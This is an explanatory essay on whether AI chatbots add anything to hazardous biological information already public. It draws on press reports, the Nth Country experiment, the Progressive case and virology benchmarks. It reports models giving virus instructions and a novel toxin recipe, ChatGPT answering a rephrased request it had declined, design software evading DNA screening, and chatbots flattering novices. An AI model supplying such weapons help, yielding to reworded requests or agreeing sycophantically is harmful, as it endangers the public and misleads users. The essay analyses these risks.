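# The claim that AI models add nothing beyond information already available online

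## What the claim says and what argument rests on it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. Some of that text deals with pathogens, poisons and explosives, and a chatbot can pass the information on to anyone who asks. Since about 2023, scientists, companies and governments have argued over whether this makes attacks more likely. AI companies and people who think the danger is exaggerated often answer that the information was already online, so the model added nothing. Anyone who accepts that answer has little reason to make chatbots refuse such questions or to keep a capable model from the public.

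*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, a New York Times article from April 2026, describes more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists shared with the newspaper. AI companies had hired some of these scientists to look for catastrophic risks in their products. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied several of the transcripts. In one, Google's Gemini listed five pathogens that could harm the cattle industry and estimated the economic damage from each. In another, ChatGPT declined to model the spread of biological material over a city but then modelled the spread of pollen over one. Google's Deep Research tool gave a scientist who asked for anonymity about 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. He thought the instructions were partly wrong but would still be a significant help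 to someone with bad intentions.

The companies all said that the chats lacked the detail a person would need to cause harm, but their other defences differed. Google's spokesperson said that the company's biology experts had judged Esvelt's Gemini chats to hold information that was, in the newspaper's paraphrase, "publicly available and not harmful". The spokesperson also said that Google's newest models would no longer answer the request for virus instructions. OpenAI's spokesperson addressed the effect on people rather than whether the information was public, saying that the pollen example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, responded about a toxin recipe that Claude had produced. She distinguished plausible-sounding text from "giving someone what they'd need to act" and did not appeal to public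 sources.

One of OpenAI's replies concerned a doctor whom the Anti-Terrorist Squad of the Indian state of Gujarat arrested on 7 November 2025. (The New York Times puts the arrest in August, but Indian reports from the time agree on November.) Police allege that he had begun to prepare the lethal toxin ricin for an attack. Their account, carried by The Week in *Gujarat ATS nabs three consipiring to carry out terror attack* (2025), links him to a handler from the Islamic State's Khorasan branch. An official told ThePrint, in *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, that the doctor had not finished making the toxin and that investigators did not know how he meant to use it. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that, according to public reports, he had sought information already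 accessible online. After an explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025, the company had similarly told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that ChatGPT had responded with "information already publicly available on the internet".

OpenAI may well be right about the doctor. According to ThePrint, poisons such as ricin are commonplace in the literature of the group he allegedly worked for, so a chatbot was probably not his only possible source. None of these reports settles whether ChatGPT got him further than an ordinary search engine would have, and there is no way to test that now.

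### Three claims in one reply

"It was already online" can mean any of three claims. The availability claim is that public sources already contain all the hazardous information a model provides. The stronger equivalence claim is that a person gets no further with the model than with those sources. The skill-barrier claim is that the difficulty of the practical work stops attackers, rather than a lack of information.

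A beginner's sourdough loaves keep coming out dense. Free baking sites cover every likely cause, from a weak starter to a cold kitchen, but the beginner can read about all of them and still not know which one spoiled the loaf. The beginner describes the loaf and the kitchen to a chatbot, which answers that the dough needed three more hours. Every fact in that answer is on the baking sites, so the availability claim is true of it. In an invented example, 200 beginners have a weekend to bake one decent loaf. Of the 100 with only a search engine, 30 succeed, compared with 45 of the 100 who also have the chatbot. In that case the availability claim would be true, but the equivalence claim would be false.

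The kitchen example illustrates most of the terms used in the debate. The control group is the 100 beginners who work without the chatbot. The baseline is the resources that the comparison allows a person who lacks the model, here a search engine, an oven and a weekend. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it, other resources being equal. Here it is 15 percentage points. Uplift depends on the baseline as much as on the chatbot. If the control group could telephone a professional baker, perhaps 45 of them would succeed too, and the uplift would fall to zero with no change in the chatbot.

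The beginners are novices, people with little or no training in the relevant field. Studies of biological risk define novices differently, so a result for one group may not hold for another. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and find hard to write down, such as knowing by touch when dough has risen enough or judging whether a cell culture looks healthy. If most loaves fail because beginners cannot handle dough, perhaps 5 in 100 succeed in either group, however good the advice. In that case the skill-barrier claim is true, and the equivalence claim is true of finished loaves, even if the chatbot's users wrote far better baking plans. The same experiment would then show a benefit from the chatbot if it scored the plans, but not if it scored the bread.

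Added risk, also called marginal risk, is the risk with the model minus the risk without it. If the yearly chance of some harm is 10 in 10,000 without a model and 12 in 10,000 with it, the added risk is 2 in 10,000. Added risk depends on the size of the uplift and on who receives it. A small uplift for a few people determined to cause harm could add substantially to the risk of deliberate attack, even though a large uplift for people who wish nobody harm adds nothing to it.

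### The argument in premises

The availability claim by itself is only a remark about where information can be found. It becomes a case against restricting models when other steps join it:

1. The hazardous information that a model gives out is already public.
2. A person could use the public sources about as well as the model.
3. So the model adds nothing to what that person can do.
4. Only added risk justifies restricting a model.
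5. So restricting the model is unjustified.

Spokespeople usually state line 1 and leave the listener to infer the rest. Line 3, the equivalence claim, does not follow from line 1 alone, as the bakers show. It also needs the premise that people can find, sort and apply public material about as well unaided. A sceptic can instead reach line 3 from the skill-barrier claim, without using the first two lines, by arguing that even unpublished information would be of little use to an attacker who cannot do the bench work. Evidence that chatbots beat search engines at finding and explaining things does not answer this sceptic, because it does not show that anyone made anything with the explanation.

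Premise 1 depends on what counts as public, which the next section covers. Experiments can test premise 2, and most of the later text concerns it: what a model does with public material, which baseline to compare it with (a choice central to the added-risk framework of Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues), what studies of written planning and laboratory trials found, and how the results differ between users and between fields. Premise 4, discussed after the evidence, is a policy principle that no experiment will settle. A person could reject it outright and hold a company responsible for what its product provides, even if a library would have provided the same thing.

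### Who holds which version

Company spokespeople mostly assert that the information is already available. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it also published a system card, a document on the model's risks. In a passage on biology quoted by Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), OpenAI named as a key risk the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" and so shorten the time users spend on research. OpenAI was making the availability claim but denying the equivalence claim. When it later answered reporters, it made only the availability claim.

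Defenders of open-weight models have a particular interest in the argument. Anyone can download such a model's parameters for free, so its maker cannot monitor its use or withdraw it, and any uplift it gives is permanent. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the case for releasing models this way in a July 2024 essay, excerpted in LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024) and Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*. He reasoned that because models learn from what is already on the internet, anyone weighing the harm a model could do should first compare it with the harm already possible through "information that can quickly be retrieved from Google" or another search engine. This version is more careful than the spokespeople's. It amounts to premise 4 with an added baseline, and it allows that a model could fail the comparison, but it does not show that any given model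 passes.

By August 2026 Zuckerberg was arguing from history. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* he wrote that bad actors could have synthesised harmful compounds "for decades but this has rarely become a significant issue", perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. This argument is about motive, so it could be sound even if models gave large uplift. In the same essay he promises everyone a tutor "with a PhD in every subject and unlimited patience". Textbooks in every subject are already public, so if the tutor is worth having, a model can add something to public text, and the equivalence claim cannot be true of models in general. It would have to rest on something specific to dangerous subjects, such as the difficulty of the lab work or the refusals that companies train into their chatbots.

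Lentzos and colleagues, who are biosecurity researchers, make both the availability claim and the skill-barrier claim. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 2024, they granted that chatbots may make hazardous knowledge easier for non-experts to reach, but held that "much, if not all, of this information" was already available to any internet user with better-than-average search skills. That qualification is a larger concession than it seems, since roughly half of all people search less well than average and might gain from a tool that searches for them. Their main argument draws on the record of state weapons programmes and terrorist plots. They argue that living organisms change and respond unpredictably to handling, so making a weapon takes long trial and error, and the skill this requires is a higher barrier than the materials. If the work were simple, they argue,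 more states and groups would have succeeded at it.

That record is real evidence, but mainly about people without training. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, asked The New York Times whether a do-it-yourself person could "disassemble a Swiss watch and then reassemble it", but he was worried about experienced people using AI. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the chats with logistical detail could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because making the virus is not necessarily their main problem. The record is also small. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer, for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether the barrier is knowledge or something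 else.

The plainest version of the equivalence claim comes from commentary on experiments from 2024. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, discussed an OpenAI study that gave some participants web search and others both web search and GPT-4. The commentary took the result as evidence that the model is "no more likely than web search to aid in building a bioweapon" and called this "a welcome antidote" to alarm. It also reported that participants with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on accuracy and completeness, but the differences were not statistically significant. Failing to find a significant difference is a weaker result than showing that there is none, and this result applies only to GPT-4.

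### Who rejects it

Critics of the argument can accept that the information is public. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, disputes premise 2. He told Transformer that there is a stark difference between typing a question to "get all the information synthesized" and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Esvelt wants companies to withhold a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users, a policy that makes sense only if the chatbot's version is more useful to an attacker than the scattered sources. RAND, an American research institute, found no significant advantage for teams with a chatbot in its own 2024 experiment. But in a report the next year, quoted in Futurism's *Bug Tester*, it concluded that models released in 2024 "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development" by guiding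 people without training through the process.

In Anthropic's view, whether the claim holds depends on the model. Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes a September 2026 report in which the company said its 2025 evaluations indicated that its older models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research. Its current models are more able to complete complex scientific work, so it has tightened their safeguards. On this account, the claim could have been true of the older models and be false of the current ones, even if the information available online has not changed.

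OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* (July 2026). The Decoder article calls it an open question whether chatbots create new risks through fast, tailored knowledge or "simply make it easier to find information that's already out there". Even if they only make information easier to find, that is uplift for someone who had searched for it and failed.

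## What it means for information to be publicly available

A fact can be public and still take a lot of work to get. For example, a beginner whose loaves come out dense could struggle to find the cause, even if the explanation is online.

| Where the information is | Baking example | What the searcher still needs |
|---|---|---|
| On a page that a plain search returns | How hot the oven should be | Nothing but time to read |
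| In a paper behind a paywall | A cereal chemist's study of sourdough | Money or a university login |
| Spread over many papers | The combined effect of flour, salt and temperature, each studied separately | The patience to read them all and the skill to combine them |
| Under a technical term | "Falling number", a millers' measure that can explain a gummy loaf | The term |
| Mixed with errors | A forum thread with five contradictory cures | A way to tell which cure is right |
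| Published with key steps left out | A bakery's recipe that never mentions how the dough should feel | The missing step |

How useful public information is depends on who is looking for it. A university researcher can read paywalled sources, and a miller already knows what a falling number is. Premise 1 of the argument, that the information is already public, is true of every row in the table. Premise 2, that a person could use the public sources about as well as the model, follows for everyone only in the top row, where a plain search returns a complete and correct page, and only if the searcher has some reason to believe that page over the other results. In the other rows, Premise 2 may hold for experts but not for novices.

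Google's biology experts judged that Esvelt's Gemini chats contained public information. Google did not describe how the experts worked, but someone checking an existing answer can use its technical terms to look up each fact separately and quickly, whereas a novice starts with only a question. This kind of check will therefore tend to find that an answer was public, however hard it would have been to find without the chatbot.

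### Why the claim is often true

Most of a chatbot's hazardous knowledge is probably public, because companies train these models largely on public text and a chatbot by itself has no laboratory. If its output includes a correct experimental result, somebody did the experiment and very probably wrote it up. Biologists publish their methods so that others can repeat them, free databases hold genetic sequences, and textbooks explain the basics. The New York Times noted that protocols once confined to scientific journals have spread across the internet.

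Lentzos and colleagues, who make the availability claim themselves, acknowledge that scientific papers amply describe experiments and techniques. They also recount an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which undergraduates asked chatbots about pandemic viruses. Within an hour, the students had a list of candidates, along with mutations already reported in the scientific literature, so the chatbots were retrieving existing information, though alarmingly quickly. The researchers add that licences, ethical rules and security concerns keep some biological data out of circulation. They mean this as a limit on AI, but it also supports the availability claim, since a model cannot repeat information that was never in its training data.

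The argument that a model adds nothing to public information works for facts that the model repeats. It works less well for selection and inference, because someone using only public text can still find the one correct page among a hundred wrong ones, or work out something that nobody has written down. In two disputes over nuclear weapons, the central question was how much selection and inference add to public information.

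### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one without seeing anything secret. A third, Robert Selden, joined them in 1965. The laboratory wanted to know how hard it would be for the next small country, the "Nth country", to do the same. All three had just finished doctorates, on subjects such as beta decay and liquid helium. They had no training in the fluid dynamics and neutron physics that weapons designers use, according to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), a once-secret account that the government has released with most of its pages blanked out. The team submitted a final design in December 1966 after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent writing up the design.

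The physicists clearly learned a great deal from the published literature. They had not studied the specialist fields as students, so they had to learn them from unclassified publications, work things out for themselves, or ask the laboratory for calculations and experiments, which its staff based only on open information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records, quotes the physicists' observation that, unlike the wartime designers at Los Alamos, they knew a bomb could be built and could read two decades of publications on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. They also noted possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, so some of what they used may not have been properly public.

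Their training also mattered. When someone at the briefings asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the reports, suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The three physicists thought that a major part of the problem was coming up with the right questions, and the laboratory took care not to help them with that. Its staff avoided volunteering information and communicated only in writing, so that their facial expressions could not give anything away. Dobson and colleagues compare this to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that the road goes to Boston without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

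A search engine is partly limited in the same way, because it works from whatever the user thought to type. A chatbot can go beyond what the user asked. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test its chatbot, told The New York Times that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". If finding the right questions was a major part of the work in 1964, a source that supplies them could matter even where every answer is public.

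Nobody can say precisely how much the library contributed and how much the doctorates did, because Livermore never gave the same library to three clever people who had not studied physics. There is also some doubt about how much the designers achieved. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, warned against citing the experiment as evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design. In the few legible lines of their critique, the laboratory's reviewers wrote that their own calculations disagreed with the designers' and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The main evidence for a large yield was Dobson's memory, decades later, of Frank telling them that the bang would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein suspected that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most.

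The records that the National Security Archive published in 2025 change this slightly. Frank told officials in 1968 that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department announcement called the design workable. But neither gives a figure, and the official behind the announcement had already heard one of the project's briefings.

Whether or not the design would have worked, American law treated it as secret from the moment the physicists wrote it down, although they had been allowed to read only unclassified material. When the Department of Energy released the reports, it withheld even the list of open publications the team had consulted. Its reviewers evidently thought that knowing which public documents to read could help somebody build a bomb. They may have been too cautious, as the National Security Archive thinks they probably were elsewhere in the same records. But the decision makes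 little sense if information loses all its sensitivity once it is public.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979, the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with an economics degree and five undergraduate science courses, had spent six months piecing it together from published material, visits to weapons plants and interviews with government employees. The magazine argued that the article merely contained data already in the public domain and "readily available to any diligent seeker". The government replied that some of the content had never appeared in print, and that even public information could become dangerous once someone had drawn it together.

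In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication and gave two answers to the magazine. He had found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. And even if part of it was public, Morland had needed skill to recognise what was relevant, and had to ask the right questions or guess well. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country move faster by steering it past blind alleys, though he did not think it would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. As an example of a blind alley, he recalled French physicists of the late 1930s who left an apparently elementary idea out of their equation for a chain reaction, a mistake no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

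A selection of public facts can be valuable. Suppose a good loaf depends on 20 choices, and bakers online recommend two options for each, one right and one wrong. All 20 right answers are public, but there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to combine the options. A page that gave the right combination would save the reader a search without containing any unpublished facts. The size of the saving depends on how easily the reader can test a guess. A baker who can change one thing at a time and see the bread improve needs about 20 loaves. If no loaf rises until all 20 choices are right, trial and error would take about half a million loaves on average.

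Only Warren's second answer bears on chatbots that rearrange public text, and the case never tested it properly. Warren also found that some concepts were not public, which gave him a separate ground for his ruling. He relied on written statements from experts who were not cross-examined, and no higher court decided the matter. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby and had worked out a design from public sources. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine ran Morland's article that November. According to Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, Warren's opinion nevertheless remains a precedent for decisions about classification.

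Hansen's letter is good evidence for the magazine's side because it shows that Morland was not the only diligent seeker. But there seem to have been few. Hansen's design was not as good as Morland's, and George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, but none succeeded.

Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's statements to the court in the lawsuit had tacitly acknowledged that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources. Without offering a rival design, the government had shown readers which public guess to believe, which is what a person needs when the truth is in print among errors. A chatbot's confirmation is less reliable than a sworn statement from the Secretary of Defense, because chatbots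 are sometimes confidently wrong, but it could still help someone narrow down the guesses.

### Output that no page contains

Some AI output is entirely new, rather than a selection of existing facts. Both chatbots and biological design tools can produce it. Chatbots work in ordinary language and need no training to use. Biological design tools are specialised models that predict the shape of a protein from its sequence, propose new proteins, or estimate what a mutation will do. They are harder for non-specialists to use. Transformer's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's shape-prediction tool, and her eyes glazed over at the results.

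One of the chatbot transcripts that Esvelt shared contains a recipe from Claude for a novel toxin, adapted from a cancer drug and intended to sterilise rodents. If the toxin is really new, the recipe was not already available online, even if everything about the drug is in the journals. Esvelt believed that a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily. Sanderford, who answered for Anthropic, disagreed. Her distinction between plausible text and usable help is the natural defence here, because a company cannot claim that a new recipe was already online. The newspaper did not report that anyone had made the substance. The recipe may be a discovery, or it may not work, in which case it adds nothing to anyone's abilities.

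A study in *Science* gives firmer evidence of novelty, but it concerns design tools rather than chatbots. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences and flag close matches. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether open-source design software could produce versions of harmful proteins that this screening would miss. These variants have different sequences but may keep the original function. Thousands got through, many because they no longer resembled any known sequence closely enough, so nobody could have found them by searching for one. The team then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection.

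It is less certain that the proteins would have done any harm. Natalio Krasnogor, a synthetic biologist at Newcastle University, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes* that the study had not considered whether anyone could make them, and that getting from a sequence to a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. But new designs do sometimes work. In 2025 Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, used an AI model called Evo to design a virus that destroys harmful bacteria.

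A defender of the availability claim could reply that the design software is free online, so anyone might have generated the same variants. The defender may be right about added risk, but this reply gives up the claim that the output was already on a page somewhere. The reply also compares one AI tool with another, so its strength depends on whether the baseline should include such tools.

The evidence is stronger still in software, where it comes from a general-purpose language model. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, many of them critical. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* reports that the company and its partners had counted more than 10,000 serious flaws by May. These are the company's own figures, and an attacker may have found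 some of the flaws earlier and kept quiet. But even a small fraction of that number would show that a language model can produce hazardous information that it did not read anywhere.

When a program's code is public, a flaw in it is in a sense public too, because anyone could read the code and find it. But that definition is so broad that every theorem would count as public once someone published the axioms. Claims about software are also easier to check than claims about biology. A programmer can often confirm a suspected flaw by running the program, whereas no one can be sure a proposed toxin works until someone makes it.

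Chatbots and biological design tools are becoming harder to tell apart. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run specialised tools for their users and explain the results in plain language. General-purpose models can already do some design work themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it reported a test in which every model could design DNA sequences that either assembled correctly or evaded screening, but none could reliably do both.

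The availability claim therefore covers the facts, sequences and protocols that a model repeats from published text, which probably make up most of what chatbots tell people about dangerous biology. It covers the individual facts in a compilation or a tailored plan, but not the work of choosing and combining them. It does not cover a new design that works or a newly discovered flaw.

A company could show that an answer only repeated public information by naming the pages that contain it. None of the spokespeople quoted by The New York Times did so, with good reason, since a list of the right pages might help an attacker. The Department of Energy withheld the physicists' reading list for much the same reason. But if publishing such a list would be dangerous, a model that finds the right pages for its user is adding something.

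## What a model does with public information

Critics of the claim argue that a chatbot can do much of the work that a search engine leaves to the user. It can find, compare and explain pages, adapt advice to the user's equipment, help work out why a first attempt failed, and raise points the user did not ask about.

### A yoghurt that never sets

In an invented example, a beginner heats milk, lets it cool until warm, stirs in a spoonful of shop yoghurt and leaves the jar overnight in an oven with only the light on. The milk is still liquid in the morning, and again after each of the next two nights. The manufacturer had heated the shop yoghurt after fermenting it, which killed the bacteria that turn milk into yoghurt, and had printed this on the tub in small letters. The beginner suspects instead that the oven is too cold.

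The beginner first needs the right search terms. A chatbot has no advantage if the yoghurt hasn't set, because many home cooks have complained in the same words and searching for "yoghurt still liquid" works well. It would have an advantage if clear liquid were collecting on top of the yoghurt, because it can supply the food science term, syneresis, from a plain description.

Search results on making yoghurt conflict. One cook keeps the jar of milk at about 43°C, while another leaves it on the counter. Both are right, because they use different bacteria. Ordinary yoghurt needs warmth, but Finnish viili sets at room temperature. A beginner who has never heard of viili sees only a contradiction, whereas a chatbot can ask which culture the beginner is using and drop the advice that does not apply.

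Other useful facts are scattered across different pages. One page gives the temperatures at which the bacteria grow, another reports how warm an oven gets from its light alone, and a third explains how slowly a full jar cools. Together they suggest that the oven was warm enough. A search engine can return all three pages, but the beginner has to realise that they are related, whereas a chatbot can combine the facts in one reply.

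Some of what the beginner finds is also hard to read. A food-science article explains that heating milk denatures its whey proteins. A chatbot can turn this into an instruction to keep the milk just below boiling for ten minutes so the yoghurt isn't thin. Virology needs this kind of translation more. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the field's public literature has too much jargon for most outsiders to understand.

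If the beginner tells a chatbot that they have no thermometer and can't afford a yoghurt maker, it can suggest a vacuum flask. A web search does about as well, because many cooks have written about making yoghurt without equipment. Search would do worse for someone with an unusual set of tools, since perhaps nobody has written about making yoghurt with them.

The difference is largest when the beginner asks what went wrong. A search engine returns a troubleshooting page with a list of possible causes. With a chatbot, the beginner can send a photograph of the jar and, in answer to a follow-up question, report that the milk smells fresh. Bacteria would have soured the milk if they had grown, so they probably didn't. A good reply would then include advice to check whether the manufacturer had heat-treated the shop yoghurt. The beginner would not have searched for this because they had not thought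 of the shop yoghurt as a possible cause.

Suppose the troubleshooting page lists six causes, including the right one, and the beginner can test one each night. Testing them in random order takes 3.5 nights on average. If the chatbot's first suggestion is right six times in ten, and the beginner otherwise tests the other five at random, the average falls to 2.2 nights. The time saved comes from testing the causes in a better order, since all six were already on the page.

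### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to find out whether models can troubleshoot real laboratory work. Götting's organisation, SecureBio, developed it with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and university researchers. Co-author Seth Donoughe told Chow for the Time article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that a typical question describes a virus, the cells it is growing in, the conditions and what has gone wrong, then asks for the most likely problem.

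SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team made its questions hard to answer by searching the web. Virologists with an average of nearly six years of research experience contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team then tried the questions on non-experts and discarded any that the non-experts could answer by searching. That left 322 questions, 221 of which included an image. The team excluded a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous.

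Virologists answered test questions in their own declared specialities that they had neither written nor reviewed, and averaged 22.1%. Ho and Berg (2025) note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, that the virologists could use the internet. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions that each had answered.

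Both scores look low partly because the test gives no partial credit. Each question has several statements, and an answer is marked right only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Suppose every question had five statements and each judgement were independent. Someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would get about 22% of questions right (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), while someone who judged 85% correctly would get about 44%. A doubled score can therefore come from a much smaller difference in accuracy on individual statements.

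Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives newer scores, comparing the company's open-weight model Beam with 12 other open models. The company used a July 2026 version of the test and only the 107 questions that need no image.

| Model | Questions | Score | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 2025 test, text and images | 33.6% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 test, text and images | 37.6% | 22.1% |
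| o3 | 2025 test, text and images | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 version, text only | 50.5% | 21.1% |
| Beam | 2026 version, text only | 52.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 version, text only | 56.4% | 21.1% |

The questions differ between the two versions, so the rise from 43.8% to 56.4% is an imprecise measure of progress. But models that anyone can download now score more than twice the experts' average, and in Reflection AI's tests they did so without a search tool. The company also ran a newer SecureBio test on laboratory work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. All 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, while the median expert scores below 31%, according to SecureBio.

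These results count against premise 2, that a person could use the public sources about as well as the model. The team removed every question that its non-experts could answer by searching, and even specialists with internet access usually failed on the rest. A model that answers about half of these questions does something that search did not do for those people. But because the test contains only such questions, it cannot show how often someone growing a virus would meet a problem that search cannot solve, which might be every day or twice a year. SecureBio thinks these are the problems on which virologists would most expect a person without experienced guidance to fail.

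Other biology tests are less informative about the equivalence claim. In ProtocolQA, models look for errors that the test's makers have inserted into published laboratory protocols. AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% on it, compared with 79% for human experts. But Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could read the correct protocol.

Virologists did surprisingly badly in their own specialities. Each official answer reflects what a few experts agreed on, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying that consensus. It thinks the models do better because their training text contains the views of so many specialists. A single virologist may be too weak a comparison, since people in laboratories ask their colleagues for help. But o3 also matched a group of top-performing virologists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting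 biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. SecureBio also noticed some questions on which the models consistently disagreed with the official answers, so a few of those answers may be wrong.

### Whether tacit knowledge is written down

The team had designed the test to measure hands-on knowledge, so o3's score initially shocked them. Götting told Transformer that people call such knowledge tacit because they are "unable to hold all these disparate pieces of information" in their heads without years of experience to connect them. On this view, what feels like instinct is partly many small facts that people have written down in different places. SecureBio mentions papers, online forums and patents.

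An experienced yoghurt maker might sniff milk that has failed to set and know at once that the bacteria were dead. Other people have written down each part of the reasoning behind that judgement: living bacteria turn milk sour, the acid makes it set, and some manufacturers heat their yoghurt after fermenting it. A model that has never smelled milk can reach the same conclusion if it has learned all three facts.

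If Götting is right, even knowledge that experts thought was unwritten is public, which gives the availability claim some support. But hardly anyone could have assembled that knowledge by searching, which somewhat weakens the equivalence claim. His explanation also weakens Lentzos and colleagues' argument that practical skill keeps amateurs out, though only for the part of that skill that someone has put into words. Nobody knows how large that part is. Donoughe told Chow that the test covers some things that experienced colleagues pass on in person and that may not appear in any paper. When a model gets such a question right, it may have picked up the answer from an obscure forum or worked it out from general principles.

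The main objection to drawing conclusions from the test is that it measures answers, while laboratory work also requires manual skill. A person can know exactly how much liquid to transfer and still contaminate the sample. Ho and Berg call physical skill that people learn by doing "somatic tacit knowledge", and they accept that written questions generally do not test it. The yoghurt example makes the chatbot look more useful than it would be for laboratory work, because making yoghurt takes almost no manual skill.

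Ho and Berg still suspect that sceptics overstate the point. Virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses do not seem to consider physical skill a much bigger obstacle than others, and some tacit knowledge is not physical. Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on a test like this would be good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous until people try the work in a laboratory.

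AI Frontiers makes a much bolder claim: only a few hundred people come from the top virology programmes, and if chatbots make their skills available to hundreds of millions, the probability of a deliberate release grows by orders of magnitude. But this assumes that a correct answer amounts to a virologist's skill, which the test does not show.

Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test also supplies the details needed to answer it, whereas a novice might not notice the important symptom or think to mention it. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Bryce Cai called the test "pretty limited" because the model answers once, with no conversation. SecureBio replies that tutorials, manuals and the chatbots themselves can bring a beginner to the point where they need expert help. The test cannot confirm this because no novices used a model in it. Scale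 AI and SecureBio later ran a study in which novices did.

### Invented details and agreeable answers

A chatbot can also leave its user worse off. The beginner might ask whether a certain brand of yoghurt contains live bacteria, and the chatbot might say yes without any basis. Or the beginner might write, "I'm sure my oven is too cold", and the chatbot might agree. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy.

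In the earlier example with six possible causes, a beginner working alone who wrongly blames the oven needs four nights on average: one lost on the oven and three to find the right cause among the other five. If the chatbot agrees and so persuades the beginner to spend three nights on the oven, the average rises to six. The uplift is then negative, though the chatbot might have found the fault at once if the beginner had described the jar without offering a theory.

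There is some evidence of this in dangerous biology. Google and Anthropic each asked experts to try to get a model (Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, respectively) to help them design, produce and release a biological threat. Transformer's report on these exercises says that models generally speed up experts' research but "actively confuse novices" by agreeing with them, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement. For novices, this assessment is more negative than the claim that models add nothing to what is already online.

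Experts have an advantage because they can recognise a bad answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 answered more than half the questions incorrectly, and its wrong answers may have sounded as confident as its right ones. Errors also add up over a long procedure. If each step in a 20-step plan has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the whole plan has only about a 36% chance of being correct.

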